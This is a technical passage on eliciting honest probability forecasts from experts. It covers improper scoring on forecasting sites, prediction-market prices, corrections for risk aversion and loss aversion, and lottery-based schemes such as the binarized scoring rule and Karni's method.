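The contests described so far use proper scoring rules, but because of how they turn scores into rewards, honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be a forecaster's best strategy. Some platforms used rules that were themselves improper, so even a forecaster who wanted only the best average score had a reason to misreport.

Sempere and Lawsen proved this for a rule used by Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other forecasting sites run on software from Cultivate Labs. These sites let people update their forecasts until a question is resolved. The sites measured each day's forecast by its Brier score, the squared distance between report and outcome, so lower was better. They averaged a forecaster's scores over the days with an active forecast, then multiplied the average by the share of days that had one. The rule was flawed because it counted only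 the days up to the resolution. If a question was due to run for 100 days but resolved after ten, someone who had forecast on all ten counted as having taken part for the whole period.

Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening at the end of the next two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it can't happen at all, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster reports q for two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0 for the remaining 50. If the event happens, the early forecast makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, the early forecast makes up only two of the 52 weeks. The average penalty is

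0.1(1 - q)² + 0.9 × (2/52)q²,

which is lowest at q ≈ 0.74. Someone who believes 10 per cent does best to report 74 per cent.

Sempere and Lawsen describe the possible distortion as practically unbounded. In their example, someone who believes the probability is 1 per cent on the first day of a two-year question should report 99.86 per cent. That figure seems to be a slip, since their own formula gives about 88 per cent, but this is still far above 1 per cent. They suggest that the Cuban missile crisis would have produced such a question if someone had asked about the chance of a nuclear exchange within two years.

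The platform can fix this simply by dividing by the number of days the question was originally due to stay open. The early forecast then has the same weight in both outcomes, and the best report in the example returns to 10 per cent. However, questions that resolve early count for less, which confuses users. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the American government tournament in which its project competed, but the other participants voted against a correction. Good Judgment's separate platform for its superforecasters used a proper rule.

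In late 2025, Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* still described a score relative to the crowd, multiplied by the percentage of "possible days" on which the forecaster had an active forecast. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change the incentive, because the forecaster can't control the crowd's score. Whether the rule is still improper depends on whether the possible days run to the planned closing date or stop when the question resolves.

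Metaculus, another forecasting platform, already handled early resolution correctly in 2021. In November 2023, for other reasons, it replaced its points with two new scores, one measured against a flat starting forecast and one against other forecasters. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, both are based on the logarithmic score, which is proper. Its tournaments still have to turn scores into prizes. Metaculus considered dividing prize money in proportion to total scores, but found that this gave everyone a very small portion, and it wanted top forecasters to receive more. A prize that rises faster than the score encourages a forecaster to exaggerate, as a risk seeker would.

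A proper rule also can't make people answer every question. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score, and whose average is already 0.16, should skip any question whose probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, even if they know that probability exactly. The principal may need the most help with these questions.

### How far a trader moves the price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event occurs. A trader who thinks the event more likely than the price implies can profit on average by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule makes the connection with scoring rules exact. An automated market maker always quotes a price, and anyone may move it. A trader who moves the price from m to r receives

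b log(r/m) if the event occurs, and b log[(1 - r)/(1 - m)] if it doesn't.

In a prediction market that uses the logarithmic scoring rule, a trader's payoff is the logarithmic score of the new price minus that of the old one. The trader can't change the old price, so a risk-neutral trader who expects to trade only once moves the price all the way to their belief.

A trader with exponential utility stops earlier. The ratio of their marginal utility after the event to their marginal utility otherwise is e^(-θD), where D is the difference between the two payments:

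D = b{log[r/(1 - r)] - log[m/(1 - m)]}.

As with any other report, the odds the trader chooses are the odds they believe multiplied by this ratio. Taking logarithms and collecting the terms in r gives

log-odds of r = (log-odds of p + θb × log-odds of m)/(1 + θb).

The new price is a weighted average, in log-odds, of the trader's belief and the old price. Suppose the belief is 0.9, the price is 0.8 and θb = 1. The trader's belief implies odds of 9 and the market price implies odds of 4, so the trader stops at odds of √(9 × 4) = 6, a price of about 0.857. With b = 100, moving the price to 0.9 would earn 11.8 if the event occurred and lose 69.3 if it didn't. Stopping at 0.857 would earn 6.9 or lose 33.6, which roughly halves the possible loss but lowers the average profit by about 0.8.

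A cautious expert who is paid directly reports a probability closer to one half than the one they believe, whereas a cautious trader stays closer to the current price, because leaving the price alone is the safe choice.

If other traders with the same belief and θ arrive one after another, each closes half of the remaining log-odds gap between the price and their belief, so the price goes from 0.857 to 0.880 and then 0.890. The original trader wouldn't make these trades, because they already hold as much risk as they want. If traders have different beliefs and each trades once, the final price depends on their order. Starting from 0.5 with θb = 1, a trader who believes 0.9 followed by one who believes 0.4 leaves the price at about 0.59. In the opposite order, they leave it at 0.73.

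*Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) gives two reasons, besides caution, why a price may not reveal what a trader knows: the trader may lack the money to move the market, or may agree with the current price and so have no reason to trade. The paper proposes a betting pool in which each player states a probability and stakes some money. Each player gets back their stake, plus their stake multiplied by the amount their score exceeds the stake-weighted average, or minus the corresponding amount if their score is below it. If two players stake $10 each, report 0.7 and 0.3, and the event occurs, their quadratic scores are 0.91 and 0.51 and they receive $12 and $8. The pool needs no outside money and collects a report from every player, but the proof that those reports are truthful assumes that players are risk neutral, which Lambert and colleagues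 defend only for small sums.

Play-money markets are often also contests, because the organiser rewards the traders with the largest balances. Witkowski and colleagues note that awarding one prize by lottery, with each trader's chance proportional to their balance, would make traders maximise their expected balance instead, as long as no money leaves the market.

### Reading a price as a probability

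News reports often treat a market price of 60 cents as a 60 per cent chance, which might be justified if the price averaged the traders' beliefs. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2006, in *Interpreting the predictions of prediction markets*, that the price need not equal that average in an ordinary market, where traders buy from and sell to each other.

Imagine a large number of risk-neutral traders with equal budgets, none of whom can move the price alone. Anyone whose belief is above the price m spends their whole budget on contracts that pay if the event occurs. Everyone else spends theirs on contracts that pay if it doesn't, at a price of 1 - m. Let h be the share of traders whose belief is above the price. The market needs equal numbers of the two contracts, so

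h/m = (1 - h)/(1 - m),

which means that h = m. A price of 0.60 therefore shows that 60 per cent of traders believe the probability is above 0.60, and nothing more. If those traders all believe 0.61 and the rest believe 0, the average belief is under 0.37. If they are all certain of the event and the rest believe 0.59, the average is over 0.83. In general, the average belief can lie anywhere between m² and 2m - m².

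Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied the same year, in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, that the price does equal the average belief under other plausible assumptions. In Manski's market, someone who believes 0.61 when the price is 0.60 bets everything they have, just like someone who is certain. A trader with logarithmic utility is more careful. If their wealth is w, they maximise expected utility by buying

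w(p - m)/[m(1 - m)]

contracts, or selling if this is negative. The trader who believes 0.61 now spends only 2.5 per cent of their wealth, while the one who is certain still spends all of it. Purchases must equal sales, so these quantities add up to zero across all traders, and the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, it is also the plain average in a large market.

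The price equals the average belief if all traders have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, but not in general. Suppose half the traders believe the probability is 0.4 and half believe it is 0.9. Under those conditions, the price is the average, 0.65. If the traders all have the same exponential utility, the log-odds of the price are the average of their log-odds, and the price is about 0.71. In Manski's market, the price is 0.50. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that for many kinds of risk-averse trader the price stays close to the average belief, with larger gaps when beliefs are widely spread or the price is near 0 or 1.

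Their assumptions about betting seem closer to how people with limited money behave, so a price is usually a reasonable guide to average belief. But Manski is right that the price alone can't establish this. Differences in wealth can change the price considerably. If the traders who put the probability at 0.9 each have three times as much money as those who put it at 0.4, the logarithmic market's price rises from 0.65 to 0.775.

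When traders have money at stake outside the market, the price can differ from their beliefs even if they all agree. Suppose all the traders have logarithmic utility and believe that a flood has probability 0.2, and each would have $100 without a flood but only $50 after one. They all want insurance, so they bid up the contract that pays after a flood until its price reaches one third of its payout. Someone who read that price as a probability would overstate the traders' shared estimate by two thirds.

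## Adjusting the payment or the report for the expert's utility

An investor who knows an analyst's utility function can either choose payments that make the analyst prefer to report truthfully, or pay by an ordinary scoring rule and use the utility function to infer the analyst's belief from the report.

### Paying the inverse of utility

Winkler described how to adjust the payments in 1969. The principal takes any proper score R and pays the sum of money whose utility equals that score:

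payment = u⁻¹(R(q, x)).

Here u⁻¹ is the inverse of the utility function, which turns utility back into money. The expert's utility from the payment is then R, so their expected utility is their expected score. Because R is proper, the truthful report maximises it. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller mention that Savage called this "paying in utiles".

For the analyst with square-root utility, the inverse is the square, so the investor can pay

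100[1 - (q - x)²]².

If the analyst believes 0.75 and reports it, the adjusted rule pays 87.89 after a success and 19.14 after a failure. The analyst's utilities are the square roots of these payments, 9.375 and 4.375, which are a tenth of what the ordinary quadratic rule pays. The analyst's average utility is therefore highest when the report is truthful.

The new rule widens the gap between the two payments from 50 to almost 69, which exposes a cautious expert to more risk, but it also makes insuring against that risk more expensive. Lowering the report from 0.75 to 0.74 now costs the analyst about 0.9 after a success, up from 0.5, and gains them only about 1.3 after a failure, down from 1.5, so lowering it is no longer worthwhile.

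The analyst bears more risk under the new rule, and the investor may have to pay for that. The best report under the ordinary rule is worth as much to the analyst as a guaranteed payment of 79.9, while the truthful report under the new rule is worth only 66.0. To make up the difference, the investor would have to multiply every payment by about 1.21. This scaling doesn't change what someone with square-root utility reports. She would then pay about 85.6 on average, compared with 80.9 under the ordinary rule, so a truthful report would cost her about 4.7 more.

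For exponential utility, payments between 0 and 100 come from the formula

-(1/θ) log[1 - (1 - e^(-100θ))R],

where R is a proper score between 0 and 1. If R is the quadratic score, the analyst with θ = 0.03, who reported 0.609 under the ordinary rule, now does best to report 0.75. That pays 73.8 after a success and 17.9 after a failure.

The method needs a utility function that has an inverse. The expert for whom a large windfall is dangerous has a utility that rises until $800,000 and then falls, so $400,000 and $1.2 million are worth the same to them and the function has no single inverse. The investor has to choose the smaller sum each time and scale the scores so that none exceeds the utility of $800,000. With the quadratic score, the payment is then $800,000 × q after a success and $800,000 × (1 - q) after a failure. This linear rule is improper for a risk-neutral expert, but the expert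 who fears a windfall reports truthfully under it, and with a belief of 0.9 receives $720,000 after a success or $80,000 after a failure.

### If the assumed utility is wrong

Suppose the investor uses the squared payments because she thinks the analyst has square-root utility. The table shows what analysts with other utility functions would report if they believed the probability was 0.75.

| Actual utility | Report under the ordinary quadratic rule | Report under the squared rule |
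|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| z^0.7 | 0.713 | 0.823 |
| Square root | 0.694 | 0.75 |
| Logarithm | 0.658 | 0.658 |

The adjustment makes a risk-neutral analyst act like a risk seeker and report that success is certain. The analyst with utility z^0.7 is risk averse, but less so than the investor assumed, and the adjustment doubles the size of the error. The adjustment does not change the report of the analyst with logarithmic utility, because squaring a payment only doubles its logarithm.

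An investor is unlikely to know the expert's utility function precisely. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that most experimental methods for measuring it assume a particular family of functions, that the measurements are noisy, and that someone's current emotional state can affect their attitude to risk. If the investor knows only an upper limit on the expert's risk aversion, she can use a rule that Chambers and colleagues constructed, which keeps all misreports within a fixed bound.

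She can't avoid the problem by finding one table of payments that suits everyone. Liu and Saona identify every rule under which truth is an optimal report for all experts with exponential utility, whatever their θ. Leaving aside reports of 0 and 1, such a rule must either ignore the report or pay a fixed higher sum when the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower sum when it doesn't. At best, the investor learns which outcome the expert thinks more likely. (Paying in chances of a prize gets around this limit.)

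If θ is known, the choice is much wider. An expert with exponential utility wants the average of e^(-θ × payment) to be as small as possible. Liu and Saona show that truth is optimal exactly when the payments have the form

s(q, x) = -(1/θ) log[H(q) + (x - q)H′(q)],

where H is positive and concave, meaning that it bends downwards. (At a kink, any slope between those on either side will do in place of H′.) This is Savage's recipe turned upside down, because a larger payment makes e^(-θ × payment) smaller. As θ approaches zero, a bounded family of these rules that settles down to a limit gives an ordinary proper rule.

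### Making the research worthwhile

So far, the analyst has already had a belief to report. When becoming informed takes costly research, the analyst can skip it and truthfully report what they already thought, and a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this. The analyst will do the research only if being informed raises the value of the payments by more than the research costs.

Liu and Saona ask which scoring rule makes an expert with exponential utility willing to bear the highest research cost, if every payment to the expert must lie between fixed limits. Exponential utility simplifies the calculation because paying a fixed cost lowers the certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. The most the expert will pay for the research is therefore the certainty equivalent of the payments with the research minus the certainty equivalent without it.

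In their example, success and failure are equally likely at first. Research is equally likely to give a favourable assessment, which raises the analyst's probability of success to 0.75, or an unfavourable one, which lowers it to 0.25. Suppose the investor pays 100 if the analyst's report is on the correct side of one half and nothing otherwise. Research raises the chance of receiving the 100 from 50 to 75 per cent, so a risk-neutral analyst would pay up to 25 for it. An analyst with θ of about 0.007 values the payments at 41.5 without research and 67.8 with it, and so would pay up to 26.3, because this analyst also values the lower risk of getting nothing. But at θ = 0.03 the most the analyst would pay falls to 20.1, and for extremely cautious analysts it approaches zero, because they care almost only about the worst outcome, which research doesn't eliminate.

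The quadratic rule does much worse here. Even with payments adjusted for a θ of about 0.007, the analyst would pay only 7.4 for the same assessment. The rule uses much of its payment range to distinguish between beliefs such as 0.70 and 0.75, and it already pays an uninformed analyst quite well for reporting one half.

Liu and Saona prove that, for two outcomes, some best rule always has just two pairs of payments, one for reports below the prior (the belief before any research) and one for reports above it. They extend a result that Li and co-authors published in 2025 for risk-neutral experts. Suppose the prior is 0.2, θ is 0.01, and payments must lie between 0 and 100. Then the rule is:

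| Report | Paid on success | Paid on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0 | 100 |
| Above 0.2 | 100 | 64.3 |

An analyst who has done no research is indifferent between the two rows, so any news makes one of them better. The payments depend only on the prior and θ, so the investor can set them without knowing how informative the research will be.

Applying the inverse of utility to a rule that is best for risk-neutral experts doesn't always give the best rule for risk-averse ones. For a prior of 0.2, one rule that is best for risk-neutral experts pays 25 after a failure for a low report, 100 after a success for a high report, and nothing otherwise. Another, the rule in the table, pays 75 more after a failure, whichever report was given. Suppose research will change the belief to 0.5 with probability one quarter and to 0.1 otherwise. A risk-neutral analyst would pay up to 9.4 for the research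 under either rule. Once the investor adjusts both rules for θ = 0.01, the analyst would pay up to 7.0 under the first rule and 12.8 under the second. The first rule usually pays little, so research mainly improves the chance of a large payment. A cautious analyst values that less than reducing the risk of getting nothing, which is the main benefit of research under the second rule, where the analyst is usually paid well.

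With three or more outcomes, the expert chooses from a menu of bets. The best bet pays the maximum on the outcomes whose probability the research raised most relative to the prior, and nothing on the outcomes whose probability it lowered most. At most one outcome pays an amount in between.

With this incentive, the investor may not learn the analyst's exact belief. Under the two-row rule, an analyst who believes 0.3 loses nothing by reporting 0.3, but would also lose nothing by reporting 0.9. If the research can have only two results, the investor can tell from the row which one occurred and work out the analyst's belief, because the model assumes she knows what each result would imply. If it can have many results, she learns only whether the news was good or bad. An investor who needs an exact probability has to accept a weaker incentive to do research.

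### When the expert weights probabilities

The inverse-utility method assumes that experts weight the utility of each outcome by the probability they assign to it. Many experiments suggest that people use other weights. In rank-dependent utility, a common model of such choices, someone who assigns probability p to the better-paid outcome gives it a decision weight w(p) and gives the worse-paid outcome 1 − w(p). The function w usually rises faster than p near 0 and 1 and more slowly in between.

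Suppose the investor knows the expert's utility exactly and pays its inverse. If success is the better-paid outcome, the expert chooses q to maximise

w(p)·R(q, 1) + [1 - w(p)]·R(q, 0).

This is the expected score of someone whose belief is w(p), so the expert reports the decision weight w(p) instead of the belief p, even though the correction for utility is perfect. Under a weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, an expert whose belief is 0.8 reports about 0.61. Their estimates for losses differ from those for gains, so the same expert might report about 0.74 if the investor gave the expert a fixed sum and then took some of it back according to the report.

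If the investor knows w, she can invert it to recover the expert's beliefs. With several outcomes, she starts with the best-paid one, whose reported probability equals w applied to the expert's believed probability. The reports for the two best-paid outcomes add up to w applied to the sum of the two beliefs. She inverts w to find that sum, subtracts the first belief to get the second, and repeats the process for the remaining outcomes. But she has to measure w first, and anyone willing to do that may not need the utility function at all.

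### Correcting the report afterwards

An investor who knows the expert's utility function can solve the odds condition for the belief. *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) proposes a correction that requires neither the utility function nor the weighting function. The correction builds on an approach that Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) used in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* to remove the effects of both functions from reported beliefs. The investor asks the expert about events whose probabilities are known, such as rolls of dice, and pays for the answers by the quadratic rule. The answers produce a curve that shows what the expert reports for each probability. If the expert reports 0.694 for a 75 per cent chance with dice and later reports 0.694 for the project, the investor infers a belief of 0.75.

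In an experiment by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 93 subjects each judged 100 statements about stock prices, then 20 about events whose known probabilities were spaced five percentage points apart. To explain what kind of statement they meant, the researchers used the example of whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861 (*Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*). In one version, subjects were paid for only one of their 120 answers, picked at random. For the events with known probabilities, subjects should have reported exactly one half 5 per cent of the time, but they reported it 15.3 per cent of the time.

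The correction assumes that people treat an event whose probability they have judged for themselves the same way as a roll of dice. The experiment in Ouagadougou casts doubt on this, because subjects' reports varied less with the true probability when they had to work it out. A curve measured with simple dice would have corrected those reports too little. Even if the method works as intended, it's unclear whether the corrected number is purely a belief. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, note that decision theorists disagree about how far a dislike of unknown probabilities is part of belief.

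The excess of reports at one half is a more practical problem. If an expert gives the same report for a 45 per cent chance and a 55 per cent chance, the curve is flat between them, and nobody can tell from the report which one the expert believed.

Rank-dependent utility explains why a flat stretch occurs. Suppose an expert with linear utility gives success a weight of 0.45 when it is the better-paid outcome, and gives failure a weight of 0.40 when failure is. If the expert reports slightly more than one half, success pays more, so the expert gains with weight 0.45 and loses the same amount with weight 0.55. If the expert reports slightly less, failure pays more, so the expert gains with weight 0.40 and loses with weight 0.60. The expert values both bets less than reporting one half, and therefore reports exactly one half. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for gains, the expert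 does this for every belief between about 0.36 and 0.64. With another function that Kothiyal and colleagues use, the range is 0.43 to 0.57.

Their remedy is to add a constant to the success payment, large enough that success pays at least as much as failure whatever the expert reports. For the quadratic rule, the investor adds 100:

S1(q) = 200 - 100(1 - q)² and S0(q) = 100 - 100q².

Like the extra payment for rain, the added 100 leaves the rule proper. Success is now always the better-paid outcome, so its weight no longer changes at one half, and different beliefs lead to different reports. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and linear utility, beliefs of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 produce reports of about 0.395, 0.421 and 0.447. All three reports are too low, and the report for 0.50 is less accurate than under the ordinary rule, but the principal can now work out the expert's belief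 from each report.

The constant also lets the principal see how the expert weights an unlikely event when it pays more than the likely one. The ordinary rule can't show this, because the expert always chooses a report that pays more for the outcome they consider more likely. Offerman and colleagues therefore had to assume that the two halves of the curve mirrored each other.

Kothiyal and colleagues didn't test their rule in an experiment. It requires a scoring rule with bounded payments, which excludes the logarithmic rule. Noise also remains a problem, because where the curve is shallow, a small slip in the report becomes a larger error in the inferred belief. In the example above, a slip of one percentage point becomes an error of about two. They also note that the flat stretch wasn't prominent in the 2009 experiment, so the simpler correction may be good enough for some groups.

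### A ready-made adjustment for loss aversion

Measuring a curve for every expert takes time. It is quicker to give everyone the same adjusted payments, if one assumes that most of the distortion comes from loss aversion. Loss aversion means that falling short of what one expected feels worse than exceeding it by the same amount feels good.

The adjusted rule does not change payments above the safe 75, and it divides the shortfall of any lower payment by a factor L. With L = 2, a report of 0.75 still pays 93.75 after a success, but pays 59.4 instead of 43.75 after a failure. The expert from the earlier example, who counts losses below 75 twice, reported 0.60 under the ordinary rule. This expert now reports 0.75, because the investor has halved the losses that the expert doubles.

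An experiment with 183 undergraduates at the University of Amsterdam compared four versions of the rule. Each subject stated the probability that a randomly drawn number would fall in a given range, for 20 different ranges. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, subjects could earn between €3 and €15, and a report of 50 per cent guaranteed €12. One group had a medium adjustment and another had a large one, with everyone in a group given the same adjustment. The large adjustment was based on earlier estimates of how strongly people dislike losses. In another group, each subject's adjustment was based on their choice from a list of 12 coin-toss gambles.

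| Payment rule | Subjects | Average error (percentage points) | Average shift towards 50% (percentage points) | Reports of exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quadratic | 45 | 12.9 | 12.0 | 39.8% |
| Medium adjustment | 42 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 23.5% |
| Large adjustment | 46 | 7.9 | -1.0 | 10.1% |
| Individual adjustment | 50 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 16.0% |

The large adjustment almost eliminated the average bias. When the true probability was 45 or 55 per cent, 62.2 per cent of reports under the ordinary rule were exactly 50 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent under the large adjustment. These results suggest that loss aversion, or something with the same effect on reports, matters more over small sums than a smoothly curved utility.

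Individual reports were much less accurate than the averages. Even with the large adjustment, a typical report missed by about eight percentage points, but the errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the averages. Tailoring the adjustment to each person did no better than using the same one for everyone, perhaps because a single choice between gambles is a poor measure of someone's loss aversion.

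A uniform adjustment can also badly distort some experts' reports. With L = 2, a risk-neutral expert treats failure as half as costly. If they believe the probability of success is 0.75, they report about 0.86. If they think success and failure equally likely, they report either two thirds or one third, and the investor wrongly infers that they favor one outcome. In the Amsterdam experiment, seven of the 50 subjects who chose from the list of gambles picked the option a risk-neutral person would choose. The adjustment therefore seems better suited to studying the average beliefs of a group like these students than to interpreting one analyst's forecast.

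### Estimating beliefs and attitudes to risk together

A corrected report can look more precise than it is. Suppose an expert with exponential utility reports 0.75 under the logarithmic rule. If the investor estimates θb at 1, she infers that the expert's belief is 0.90, as in the earlier example. But if θb could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the belief could be between about 0.84 and 0.94.

Economists can take account of this uncertainty by estimating beliefs and attitudes to risk jointly. They ask people to choose between gambles with known chances as well as to report probabilities, then find the combination of attitudes and beliefs that best explains all of the answers. Any uncertainty about attitudes to risk carries over into the estimated beliefs, so the margins of error are often wide, but they show more realistically how much the reports reveal. The estimates still depend on the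 chosen model of behaviour, and joint estimation can't correct for choosing the wrong one.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller propose an estimator for a principal who wants only the average belief of a large group. She knows how risk aversion is distributed in the population, but not how risk averse each expert is. For each report, she works out which belief would have led to it at each possible level of risk aversion, and averages these beliefs, weighting each by how common that level is. She then averages the results across all the experts. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller state that this estimate approaches the group's true average belief as the number of experts grows, and their simulations suggested that the errors were manageable even in small groups.

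However, their proof seems to contain a mistake. It assumes that an expert's report reveals nothing about how risk averse the expert is, although more risk-averse experts give more cautious reports. Suppose everyone in a large group believes 0.9 and is paid by the logarithmic rule. Half are risk neutral and report 0.9, while the other half have θb = 1 and report 0.75. A report of 0.9 could come from a risk-neutral expert who believes 0.9 or a risk-averse one who believes about 0.988, so the estimator assigns it about 0.944. It likewise assigns 0.825 to a report of 0.75. The overall estimate is about 0.884, and adding more experts doesn't move it toward 0.9. This is still much closer than the plain average of the reports, 0.825. The estimator is exact if everyone is equally risk averse, and should be nearly so if they differ only slightly.

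## Paying with chances of a fixed prize

All the adjustments and corrections described so far depend on knowing something about how the expert values money, and a mistake about that leads to a mistake in the inferred belief. The investor can avoid this problem by fixing two sums of money in advance and letting the score determine only the expert's chance of getting the larger one.

### Why two prizes are enough

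Suppose the investor will pay the expert either a low prize L, which may be nothing, or a high prize H. If the chance of the high prize is c, the expert's expected utility is

(1 - c)·u(L) + c·u(H) = u(L) + [u(H) - u(L)]·c.

The expert's report can't change u(L) or the difference in brackets. That difference is positive for any expert who prefers the high prize, so the expert wants c to be as large as possible, however cautious or reckless they are. The shape of the utility function between L and H doesn't matter, because the investor only ever pays L or H.

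The investor then sets c equal to a proper score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With the quadratic rule, the expert's overall chance of the high prize is

p[1 - (1 - q)²] + (1 - p)[1 - q²],

which is the expected score. The truthful report maximises it.

An expert who believes the probability of success is 0.8 and reports it truthfully has a 96 per cent chance of the prize after a success and a 36 per cent chance after a failure, or 84 per cent overall. Reporting 0.7 gives chances of 91 and 51 per cent, or 83 per cent overall. Reporting 0.5 gives a 75 per cent chance either way.

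When the investor paid the score in cash, a cautious expert liked reporting one half because it guaranteed 75. Now the same report gives a 75 per cent chance of the prize. The expert ends up with either L or H whatever they report, so shading the report towards one half no longer works as insurance.

### From Smith to the binarized scoring rule

The statistician C. A. B. Smith described this idea in 1961 and wrote that he had adapted it from Savage's 1954 book, but Savage attributed it to Smith in a 1971 paper. Schlag and van der Weele (2013) point this out in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, and add that Roth and Malouf were the first to use the idea in an experiment, a study of bargaining published in 1979. In *Discovering Personal Probabilities When Utility Functions are Unknown*, Allen (1987) used lottery tickets to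 build scoring rules for an expert whose utility function the principal doesn't know.

The version that economists now usually cite is the binarized scoring rule of Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, which appeared in a journal in 2013. For a yes-or-no event, it works as follows:

1. The expert reports a probability q.
2. The principal and the expert see whether the event occurs.
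3. The principal calculates the score, such as 0.96 for a report of 0.8 followed by a success.
4. The principal draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
5. The expert gets the high prize if the number is below the score, and the low prize otherwise.

A random number of this kind has a 96 per cent chance of falling below 0.96, so an expert who scores 0.96 has a 96 per cent chance of winning the prize. The number must be independent of the event and the report. Hossain and Okui describe the same comparison in terms of errors, where the expert wins if the squared error is smaller than the random number.

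Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) explain in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* that the same procedure works with any proper score that has upper and lower limits. The principal subtracts the lowest possible score from the expert's score and divides the result by the range. As with the lotteries for forecasting contests, the logarithmic rule doesn't qualify.

Hossain and Okui also apply the method to quantities other than probabilities. Suppose an analyst thinks a product's sales are equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 million, and the principal knows they can't exceed 10 million. If the chance of the prize falls in proportion to the squared error, the analyst's best report is the mean, 4 million. If it falls in proportion to the size of the error, the best report is the median, 2 million. Schlag and van der Weele show how to elicit a variance, provided the principal will see two independent outcomes.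 Half the squared difference between them equals the variance on average, so the expert can forecast that number.

The range of the random number has to cover the largest possible squared error. In the sales example, that could be as high as 100, measured in millions squared. If the principal draws a number between 0 and 25 instead, the analyst is certain to lose if the error exceeds 5 million. The analyst does best to report 1.5 million, giving up any chance of the prize if sales reach 9 million and trying to be accurate in the other two cases.

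### What the lottery costs

A larger prize doesn't distort the expert's report the way a larger cash payment does. The expert with $1,000 and logarithmic utility reported 0.659 for a belief of 0.75 when the quadratic rule's top payment was $100,000. If the investor instead offers a chance of winning a $100,000 prize, the same expert reports 0.75.

The incentive is still weak close to the truth, since an expert who reports 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point. The investor can make that point worth more by raising the prize, but to a cautious expert, a prize ten times as large is worth less than ten times as much.

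Cautious experts also dislike all-or-nothing payments. For the earlier analyst with square-root utility and a belief of 0.75, a truthful report earns an 81.25 per cent chance of a prize of 100, which they value the same as a certain 66.0. The squared payments designed for their utility function made a truthful report worth the same amount to them, but on average those payments cost the investor 70.7, while the lottery costs 81.25.

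The investor would have to raise the prize to about 121 to make the lottery as attractive as the ordinary quadratic rule, which is worth 79.9 to this analyst. She would then pay about 98.3 on average, compared with 85.6 under the squared payments. She would pay the extra 12.7 to avoid having to know the analyst's utility function.

### Karni's method

In 2009 Karni published another method that uses two fixed prizes. The expert reports q, and the principal draws a random number k between 0 and 1. If k is no higher than q, the expert gets a bet that pays the high prize if the event occurs. Otherwise, the expert gets a lottery that pays the high prize with probability k. Hossain and Okui note that David Grether had suggested the same mechanism less formally in 1981.

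Healy presents the method as a list of 100 choices. In row 1, the expert chooses between a bet that pays the prize if the event occurs and a 1 per cent chance of the prize. In row 2, the alternative to the bet is a 2 per cent chance, and so on up to 100 per cent. The principal draws one row at random and carries out the expert's choice there. Reporting q means choosing the bet in every row up to q and the stated chance in every row after it.

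Suppose the expert believes the event has probability p. In row k, the bet gives them a chance p of the prize and the alternative gives them a chance k. They should therefore take the bet when k is below p and the alternative when k is above p, which is what a truthful report does. If they report a number q above p, they get the bet in the rows between p and q, where the alternative offered a better chance. If q is below p, they get the alternative in the rows between q and p, where the bet offered a better chance. The misreport changes nothing in the other rows. It can therefore make the expert worse off but never better off, whichever row the principal draws.

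The table shows the chance of winning for an expert with a belief of 0.80.

| Row drawn | Report of 0.70 | Report of 0.80 | Report of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 70 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 71 to 80 | 71% to 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 81 to 90 | 81% to 90% | 81% to 90% | 80% |
| 91 to 100 | 91% to 100% | 91% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

Economists had long used lists like this to find out what people would pay for things. *Explaining the BDM*, a note on the general method, uses the example of a cheeseburger. If someone switches from the cheeseburger to the lottery when the chance of winning $20 reaches 30 per cent, the cheeseburger is worth about as much to them as that chance. In Karni's version, a bet on the event replaces the cheeseburger.

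*Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two forms of Karni's method. In the declarative form, the expert states the number. In the clock form, the offered chance rises gradually and the expert decides when to give up the bet, so they face one simple comparison at a time.

Karni's method turns out to be a scoring rule as well. Averaged over the possible values of k, the chance of the prize is

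½[1 - (1 - q)²] + ½ if the event occurs, and ½[1 - q²] if it doesn't.

This is half the quadratic score, plus a 50 per cent chance of the prize if the event occurs. Since that added chance doesn't depend on the report, the truthful report is still best. Halving the score halves the penalty for errors, so reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the chance of winning the prize by about half a percentage point rather than one.

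The principal can increase the penalty for the misreports that matter most to her by drawing some rows more often than others. Suppose the investor breaks even at a probability of 0.70 and mainly wants to know whether the expert's belief is above or below that. She tosses a coin, then draws from rows 61 to 80 after heads and from the whole list after tails. Reporting 0.70 with a belief of 0.80 now lowers the expert's chance of winning the prize by three times as much as before. Truthful reporting is still best for the expert, because the proof works row by row and doesn't depend on how likely each row is to be drawn.

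### Why the list asks less of the expert

An expert facing the binarized quadratic rule must compare pairs of chances, such as 96 and 36 per cent against 91 and 51 per cent. Only an expert who multiplies each chance by the probability of the corresponding outcome and adds the results is sure to choose correctly. Healy calls this step subjective-objective reduction. He shows that an expert for whom every rescaled version of the rule works must combine chances in this way.

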